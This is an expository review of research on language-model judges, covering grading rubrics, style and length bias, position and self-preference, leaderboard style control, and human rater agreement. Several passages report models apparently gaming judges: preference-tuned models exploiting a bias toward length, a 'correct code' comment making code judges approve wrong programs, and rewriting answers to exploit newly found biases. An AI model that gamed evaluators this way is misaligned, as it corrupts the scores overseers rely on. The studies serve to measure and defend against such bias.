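Adding detail to a judge's prompt can also make it less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was 99.6% accurate with the "base" prompt design and 82.3% with the "long" one, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same with both (96.8% and 97.2%). A short rule that changes the standard, such as putting the instruction first, seems likely to work better than a page of definitions.

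### Grading against a list of requirements

Another way to hold a judge to the instruction is to break the instruction into separate requirements and ask for a yes or no on each. The response's score is the share it meets:

score = (requirements met) / (requirements in the list)

The list for the earlier request about bread has two items: the response explains why bread goes stale, and it has at most 25 words. The dull 15-word response scores 2/2, and the friendly 110-word one scores 1/2. The freezing tip earns no points because it isn't on the list.

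The fraction can mislead when responses fail in different ways. A 20-word response about how to bake bread would also score 1/2, though it is much less useful than the long one. *IF-RewardBench* avoids such cases by counting one response as better only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. It has 842 instructions, averaging more than five requirements each, and about seven responses per instruction for the judge to rank. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed much in style or writing quality, so a judge can't do well just by preferring polished writing.

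The table shows how closely judges' rankings matched the correct order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the first column, the judges compared whole responses in pairs. In the second, they went through the list.

| Judge | Overall comparison | Requirement list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
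| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |

The list helped every judge, and generally helped the weaker ones more. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609 with a list, and people reached 0.755. Reward models can only give an overall score, and none exceeded 0.2. They may have done so badly because they had very little difference in style to judge by.

Part of the gain comes from the people who corrected the lists. They had already read the instruction carefully and found its requirements, so the judge didn't have to. When GPT-4 wrote its own questions for LLMBar, its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points over the rules alone.

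Checking the requirements one at a time also helps. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found that GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it judged each requirement in a separate call, and 70.4% when it judged them all at once. (These figures give equal weight to met and unmet requirements.) *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results, as earlier researchers recommended, to avoid halo effects, in which a judgement of one quality affects the others. Hosking and colleagues suspected that their crowd raters were also subject to halo effects.

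Separate calls also bring different judges' scores closer together. When three judges scored the same model's responses against a whole list of requirements at once, without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. With separate calls and reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%, which is still wide enough for the choice of judge to change which of two models looks better.

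Pan and colleagues also collected 1,452 hard cases, on which four judges still disagreed after a second look. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right on about 56% of these, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% and o3 scored 84.8%. But o3 and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, decided the labels for these cases, which inflates o3's score. People agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels from the whole test, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

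Results from exam grading support the use of lists even more strongly. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges with a marking scheme gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and showed no bias towards length. Without the scheme, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But nearly all of the benefit came from including the official answer in the scheme, and open-ended requests, such as one for a moving eulogy, have no official answer.

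Comparing answers in pairs can also work better than scoring them against a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade written legal answers, describes a test with answers written at three levels of quality, where pairwise comparison recovered the intended order more accurately. The review still favours rubrics for exams, because a student can see and contest each point.

A list also limits the judge to the requirements its writer thought of. For example, the only requirement for a question about a medicine might be that the response makes no false claims about it. A response about a different medicine meets this requirement because it makes no claims about the first one, so a judge that follows the list exactly must pass it, even if the judge detects that the response doesn't answer the question.

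### Judges that reason before they answer

Zeng's team asked ordinary models for only a short explanation. Most recent studies of models trained to reason at length find that they make better judges. When Wen, Niu and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its ranking score with a requirement list fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Qwen3 32B's score fell less, from 0.285 to 0.253. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning also made a judge more consistent in a test of bias towards wordy responses (83.5 with reasoning, 73.9 without).

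How much reasoning helps a judge depends on what the judge has to check. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on *JudgeBench* and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most with maths and coding, where the judge could verify steps. It helped little on knowledge and safety questions, and sometimes made judgments worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that also look at images, found that reasoning helped models with 8 billion parameters apply stated criteria but did little for models with about 30 billion.

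Even a short explanation can help if the question is narrow enough. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4.1 gained 6.7 points from giving its reasons before deciding whether a response met a single requirement. In PRIMEAPE, where each separate call was about a broad quality such as truthfulness or naturalness, asking for reasons lowered the average score by 1.5 points. A judge checking whether a response contains three tips can use its explanation to count them, but one choosing the better response can use it to praise the formatting. That would also explain GPT-4's loss on LLMBar, though the studies used different models and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

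Reading a model judge's explanation is a poor way to catch its mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations that judges had given for wrong verdicts, without the instruction or the responses. Readers could tell which verdict the judge had reached in 87% of cases, and the explanation pointed to the correct verdict in only 2%.

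## How much of a preference is style, and whether it can be removed

A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal whether bullet points swayed its verdict, so researchers change the responses and see whether the verdict changes too. They write two responses with the same content, vary one feature, such as formatting, and count how often the judge departs from a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, scores a judge's bias as

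b = (share of pairs where it picks the version with the feature) − (share where it picks the version without it)

Suppose a judge sees 100 such pairs, picks the formatted version in 84, picks the plain one in 8 and calls the other 8 ties. Its score is 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the judge picks the version without the feature more often. A score of zero is ambiguous because a judge can get it either by calling every pair a tie or by choosing at random.

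### Formatting and length

Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. It also expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 by elaborating without adding facts. The first two columns of the table give the bias scores, and the last gives the share of 30 pairs in which the judge chose the markdown answer over the plain one.

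| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer response | Markdown chosen, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

Soumik calls formatting the dominant bias, which is true of every judge here except Llama. The judges differed more on length. In one place Soumik writes that all five preferred the shorter response, but that contradicts the scores above, which are based on which response was actually longer. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused length with position.

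Markdown might be easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the versions in the same 30 pairs, and picked markdown 57% of the time. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first response all 30 times. With only 60 verdicts, the true rate could be from about 44% to 70%, and the top of that range is close to Llama's 73%. The two annotators also agreed on only 53% of pairs, and one of them had designed the study. The gap between human and model preferences is convincing for the two Gemini models, but its size is uncertain.

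Llama's preference for markdown is stronger than 73% suggests, because it called seven of the 30 pairs ties and chose markdown in 22 of the other 23. Without ties, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the two people.

The preference for markdown was strongest on technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version of every maths answer, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, in which case some of this preference is good judgement rather than bias.

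These scores measure how style affects a judge's choice between equally good responses, not how often it outweighs a real difference in quality. A judge with a strong preference for formatting can still reject a well-formatted response that answers the wrong question. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown of the five judges, but it was also the most accurate on 200 pairs from LLMBar, at 83.5%. GPT-4o had the weakest preference and scored 73.4%.

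### Nine ways to prompt a judge

Soumik compared an uncorrected baseline and eight corrections, including swapping the order of the responses, scoring five criteria first, reasoning step by step, and taking a majority vote of several calls or several models. The table compares the baseline with a combined strategy, in which the judge sees the responses in both orders, reasons and scores the criteria each time, and calls a tie if its two verdicts differ.

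| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Right on LLMBar | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |

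Four judges agreed with people more often, and all four also became more favourable to long responses. Soumik gives conflicting counts of how many of the gains in agreement survive a correction for multiple tests, but Claude's and Flash's survive in both. Perhaps the judges agreed with people more because people also like long responses. Some of Flash's gain may have come from ties, since people called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties and Flash's ties rose from 17 to 65. Claude's preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that the strategy had removed bias.

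In each LLMBar pair, one response is correct, so a tie is always an error. GPT-4o's score fell 11 points when it judged each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. Step-by-step reasoning in a single call worked better, raising Claude's score from 74% to 87% and lowering its preference for markdown to 0.49. However, the 2023 version of GPT-4 had scored lower on LLMBar when it explained its choice first.

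### When style and substance conflict

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell a good research idea from a well-presented one. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or sounding more certain, as did the assertive responses that misled Hosking's crowd raters. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, weakening the logic or adding useful information. A few combined weak substance with persuasive writing.

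The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji's team called the result SciStyleBench and used three measures:

- Style shift: the average difference, in either direction, between the score of a restyled idea and that of a plain paraphrase.
- Substance recognition: how often the version with stronger substance got the higher score.
- Wins under conflict: how often a strong idea in plain words outscored a weak one in persuasive words.

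Four general-purpose judges had an average style shift of 0.566 points, and averaged 50.4% on substance recognition and 55.4% under conflict. Equal scores count as failures on the last two measures, so 50% isn't quite the same as guessing. The judges also differed widely. Without background literature, the small Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong idea in 94% of conflicts, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75% and Llama 3.1 8B in 1%.

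A low style shift can be misleading. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to review papers, had a shift of 0.078 when it also read a fixed set of abstracts from the field. But it never gave the stronger idea a higher score, so it was insensitive to substance as well as style. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse.

Some of the shift in ratings after restyling may also reflect a real change in quality. The largest shift was in clarity (1.185 points), and padding an idea with rhetoric can make it less clear. Two annotators checked 240 restyled ideas and judged about 90% to be as good as the originals, but only 82.5% of those with the most hype.

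Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring barely helped. Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the style of each text and write notes on what the judge should discount. Substance recognition rose to 75.9% and wins under conflict to 89.9%, but the style shift fell only to 0.501. When a general language model wrote the notes instead, wins under conflict were 85.3%, but the style shift nearly doubled to 0.999. The judges had probably started to penalise persuasive writing, which is also a style bias.

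Program code makes a cleaner test because an unused function or a comment can't change whether a program works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs in five languages. They then made six superficial changes, including adding the comment "correct code" at the top. The table shows how often four judges, all since replaced by newer models, approved the Python programs with and without that comment.

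| Judge | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The falsely reassuring comment made every judge more lenient. Llama had been so strict that the added leniency raised its overall accuracy from about 66% to 71%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the comment improved its judging.

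Comments that described the wrong task cut GPT-4o's approval of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%, while random 24-letter variable names usually made judges more lenient. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's approval of incorrect programs from about 37% to 53%. When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before deciding, the average shift on incorrect programs roughly halved, but overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

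### The order of the responses

The order of the responses changed roughly one in six of GPT-4o's verdicts on the MT-Bench pairs, even though neither position had much of an advantage overall. GPT-4o called 14 ties when it saw each pair once and 83 when it had to give the same verdict in both orders. Soumik's judges had position scores of at most 0.04, but that test used two identical responses, which a judge can easily call a tie, so the low scores are weak evidence that judges have stopped favouring whichever response comes first.

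Judges do worse when they must choose between two equally good responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models such pairs in both orders. Their figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the same response both times in about 84% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 16%. Unless Llama often failed to give a usable answer, its choice mostly depended on the order of the responses.

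The order of the score descriptions in the grading prompt also affects a model judge's scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the same descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. This changed 20–24% of the scores GPT-4o gave to the same responses, depending on the dataset.

### Whether judges favour their own responses

A strong model may prefer its own responses because they are better. *Beyond the Surface (2025)* therefore subtracts an independent estimate of quality from the score that a judge gives its own response. If the judge gives its response 8 and the independent estimate is 7, its self-preference is 1.

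A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, since a question it got wrong is probably hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the other model's response as often as its own, the cause isn't self-preference.

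On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen2.5 0.5B voted for its own inferior responses 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior responses just as often, so its votes were effectively random. The stronger judge, Qwen2.5 32B, voted for its own inferior responses only 22.3% of the time, but this was 11.9 points more often than it voted for other models' inferior responses, so about half of these mistakes were due to self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that only about half the results remained statistically significant.

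Yang's team paired each judge's responses with others that two independent judges had scored within 0.25 points of them, out of 10. They measured how often the judge picked its own response in both orders, then subtracted a baseline rate measured on pairs written by other models. The result ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat (0.741 − 0.434) to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.193 − 0.422), so some judges rate their own responses less favourably than other models'.

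The baseline doesn't seem to remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each pair of other models' responses enters the baseline twice, once with each response as the target. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers lists and writes lists would score as self-preferring without recognising its own work. Llama 3.2 3B scored a near-perfect −0.001 only because it was consistent on about 1% of pairs.

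Evidence that judges respond to authorship itself is clearer when researchers tell them who wrote the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Labelling the work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author would remove this effect, but not a preference for a familiar style.

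Self-preference may also be too small to change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same models on AlpacaEval. All three put GPT-4 Turbo first and Claude second, so Claude and Mistral both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Prompts can't make a judge ignore length, but researchers can estimate how much length affects its verdicts and subtract that. Dubois's team asked what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its responses were as long as its opponent's. They fit this regression to the judge's verdicts:

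P(model wins) = logistic(q + s × tanh(d) + t)

Here q is how much better the model is than its opponent, d is how much longer its response is, in standard deviations, and s is how strongly length affects verdicts on this model. The term t accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The tanh function levels off, so each extra hundred words counts for less than the last.

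Suppose q = −0.5, s = 1 and t = 0, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the total is 0.26, and the model should win about 56% of the time. Setting d to zero corrects for length by removing the length term, so the total becomes −0.5 and the win rate falls to about 38%. AlpacaEval does this for every instruction and averages the resulting win rates.

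To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. An ideal correction would give a model the same win rate under every prompt if its responses were equally good.

| Model | Concise, raw → corrected win rate | Standard, raw → corrected | Detailed, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
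| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it only reduced the gap between concise and detailed responses from 13.8 points to 12.2. We can't tell from the win rates whether the concise responses left out something useful and deserved to lose, or whether the correction missed some of the bias.

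Rankings changed a lot. The same GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose responses were more than twice as long, fell 8. Open models trained by preference optimisation fell the most, and Dubois's team suspects they had been exploiting the judge's bias towards longer responses.

The correction also needs each model to write both long and short responses, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. Suppose the responses of the model in the example above are always one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. Then q = −0.5 with s = 1 fits the verdicts exactly as well as q = 0.26 with s = 0, since both total 0.26. But the corrected win rate is 38% in the first case and 56% in the second. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem.

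### Style control on the Arena

Arena's researchers added a similar correction in August 2024. They explained it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the same post that defended style as part of what people want. They extended the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log odds of A beating B are no longer just the difference in strength:

log odds = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature of style (length, lists, headings or bold type), and each γ is how much that difference affects votes. The software fits the γs and the models' strengths together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

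The differences are relative. For length, z starts as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The researchers then normalise the values so that the γs are comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so a large part of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer responses. By contrast, most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown even when the content was the same.

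If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. That equals an advantage of about 43 Elo points, more than the 31 points that separated first place from tenth in October 2026. The coefficient comes from 2024 votes and may have changed since, but an effect of this size could reorder today's leaders.

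The table shows how some ranks changed in 2024. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the researchers controlled for style, two small models that had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked well below it. The top model stayed first, so style wasn't the whole reason for its lead. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features the researchers controlled for, so a "style-controlled" rank is only meaningful alongside a list of those features.

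Arena's method has an advantage over AlpacaEval's in that it can correct the score of a model that always writes at length, because it estimates a single length effect from the votes on all models. But it assumes that length helps every model equally and on every kind of prompt. Scale AI's rival ranking also includes style control.

### What the corrections get wrong

Both methods compare which responses won with how long they were, without changing any response's length, so they can penalise responses that are long because they are thorough. In 25 of Soumik's pairs, one response was a full answer of about 485 words and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges correctly preferred the full answer in 88–100% of cases, but a regression on those verdicts would count this as a very large preference for length.

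LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024 and planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial could have the same model write short and long responses to the same prompt, then ask people whether the long ones contain more of what they need. Without that check, a corrected ranking only estimates how the models would compare if their responses looked alike.

Style is also harder to separate from instruction-following when the user has asked for a particular length or format. In the stale bread example, the 110-word response breaks a 25-word limit, so its length is an error as well as a matter of style. Correcting for the judge's general preference for length can't make the judge apply the limit. Soumik recommends putting responses into the same format before judging them, which would remove the preference for markdown. But if the instruction asked for a table, reformatting would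 also remove the evidence of whether the model had produced one.

The corrections also don't remove the effect of features that nobody measured. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to its list, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but still warned that cheerful responses might also be better ones. Dubois and colleagues found that even responses with almost no information could earn inflated scores. Once length is controlled for, developers who want a higher rank have a reason to look for other features that judges like.

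Model judges seem to have many biases beyond the known ones. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, started with seven known biases and had a language model search for more. The model rewrote wrong answers, studied a judge's explanations for choosing them, and proposed new biases to test. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that copy the wording of the source. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' average error rate on *JudgeBench* by 6.9 points.

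The counts are probably too high, because Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, and some would pass that test by chance. They also found fewer biases in larger judges of the same family, with 48 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 27 in the 7B version and 19 in the 14B. But when they used the method to build a harder version of *JudgeBench*, four of five powerful judges did no better than guessing. Correcting for style doesn't make the remaining preference a measure of correctness, and Feuer and colleagues found that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures.

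## Whether raters agree enough for there to be something to measure

Any ranking built from votes depends on raters sharing some idea of what makes a response better, even if the ranking is corrected for style. When two raters choose differently, one may have skimmed the responses or clicked the wrong button. Both may have read carefully but wanted different things, such as a quick answer and a thorough one. Or the prompt may be ambiguous, with each response right under a different reading.

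Careless votes are the easiest to fix, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If each rater picks the better response 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will pick it about 84% of the time. Researchers can also screen raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback and compares it with real ratings, gave 34 crowd workers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. This excludes people who click at random, but also careful people whose tastes differ from the researchers'.

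When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the minority isn't making a mistake, and more votes only measure the split more precisely. It makes more sense to report the split, or to rank models separately for people who want different things.

Evaluators need to know more about the user when a prompt is ambiguous. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" and proposes adding follow-up questions with answers, which might tell an evaluator that the user is pregnant. Without such context, each rater has to guess, and adding more raters doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

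### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real users. Three to five people judged each pair of responses. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The table leaves out refusals, which caused disagreement mainly in MultiPref.

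| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt and asks what to do next. Both responses pretend to be the server, so two raters who cared only about instruction-following could still disagree about this pair.

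Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of their ten categories covers careless raters ("Errors" means errors in the responses). Almost any two responses differ in length, so a researcher can usually find a plausible reason for a careless vote. A better test would show people the same pair again a few weeks later. Someone with a real preference should make the same choice, while someone who clicked at random would often switch.

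A single majority label discards disagreement between raters, which can be useful information. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people had split as when they had agreed. Model judges also still picked a winner when people disagreed, which penalised models for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt. Reward models that predicted a range of opinions instead of one score were better at recognising divisive pairs.

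A judge can also be too consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, training a model to score higher on a reward model built from human ratings raised its win rate up to a point and then lowered it. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the ratings, the decline didn't appear, so a developer would have thought it safe to keep training. The researchers reproduced the decline by using 13 different simulated raters and reversing a quarter of their choices at random.

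### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters compare a strong model with a weak one on 100 prompts. Each picks the strong model 80 times, and they make the same choice on 74 prompts. By chance, both would pick the strong model on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of prompts and the weak one on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each rater had picked the two models equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48.

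The best-known agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies treated ties differently and not all of them measured agreement between one person and another. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the published rates.

| Study | Who was compared | Ties | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | One crowd rater with the majority of three others | Not allowed | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |
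| MT-Bench | Two raters, mostly graduate students | Counted as a third option | 63% | about 36% | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench | The same raters | Left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| LLMBar | Two experts | Not allowed | 94% | 50% | 0.88 |

Zeng and colleagues cite the 66% and the 63% as low agreement and compare both with a chance rate of 50%. That rate is right for *AlpacaFarm*, but MT-Bench's raters had three options. Zheng and colleagues give MT-Bench's chance rate as 33%, which assumes that raters use all three equally often. But they had asked raters to use ties sparingly, and their vote counts suggest that about 21% of votes were ties, which makes chance agreement about 36%. MT-Bench's 63% is therefore further above chance than *AlpacaFarm*'s 66%.

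The *AlpacaFarm* figure also overstates how often two individual raters agree, because it measures agreement with a majority of three, which varies less than one person's choice. If raters are equally likely to pick the more popular response on every pair, 66% agreement with the majority implies only about 62% agreement between two individuals, or a kappa of 0.23.

Most disagreement between people on MT-Bench was mild. Going by the same vote counts, in about two-thirds of disagreements one person chose a response and the other called a tie. Two people chose opposite responses in only about 13% of all comparisons between them.

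Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit when ratings are close. All these figures show agreement above chance, so people share some standard for ordinary prompts, but one person's vote is weak evidence of what another would choose.

### When both responses are acceptable

A rater who finds both responses acceptable may still have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these forced choices from lapses of attention and from real differences in how people interpret the task. It proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

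Suppose 100 people compare a short response with a long one. Forty accept only the short one and 60 accept both. If those 60 break the tie by choosing the longer response, it wins 60 to 40, even though everyone accepts the short one. If they toss a coin instead, the short response wins by about 70 to 30, although nobody's opinion of the responses has changed. If people could mark every acceptable response, the short one would get 100 marks and the long one 60, however they broke ties. A tie button would also help, but *AlpacaFarm*'s raters didn't have one.

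Guerdan's team tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method of choosing a judge compares single forced choices, and the judge it ranked best performed 34% worse than the one the team's own method selected. People disagree more about toxicity than about whether a response meets a word limit, so the loss might be smaller for checkable instructions. It could be just as large for a request like the PostgreSQL one.

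### Differences between groups of raters

Some disagreement among raters appears to be systematic rather than noise, since large groups of raters rank models differently. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. It ranked second and tenth among Britons in the same age groups.

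*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found little difference between age groups from 25 to 64. The youngest and oldest groups differed more, but each gave fewer than 200 ratings, so the larger differences may be due to chance. Among people aged 25–54, about two-thirds of the models had Bradley-Terry strengths between −0.15 and 0.15. Even models at opposite ends of that range would split votes only 57 to 43, so the age groups may have agreed partly because none of them saw much difference between the models. Age groups may also disagree less about marketing ideas than about the conversations in the other study.

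Individual readers differ too. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared texts from models with and without reasoning. They differed from one another on all three pairs of models, which suggests lasting differences between readers. Most preferred DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but only slightly, with R1 winning about 43% of the time on only 20 pairs of texts. The model judge chose R1 almost every time, and its consistency on texts that divided people is a clearer problem than its preference for a different model.

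### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even in a large dataset where individual differences should average out. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they could remove to change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

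In both votes, a GPT-4 preview unexpectedly lost to a small model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to another. Unexpected results have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry ranking. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its estimated strength down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

In one of the two, a computer science student had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects such as compilers and memory allocators, while the small model suggested chatbots and image recognition, which needn't involve C++. GPT-5.1 compared the responses and rated only GPT-4's as meeting the C++ requirement. The user may have overlooked this or found chatbots more exciting. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the users may have misclicked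 or not been paying attention, but adds that nobody can know.

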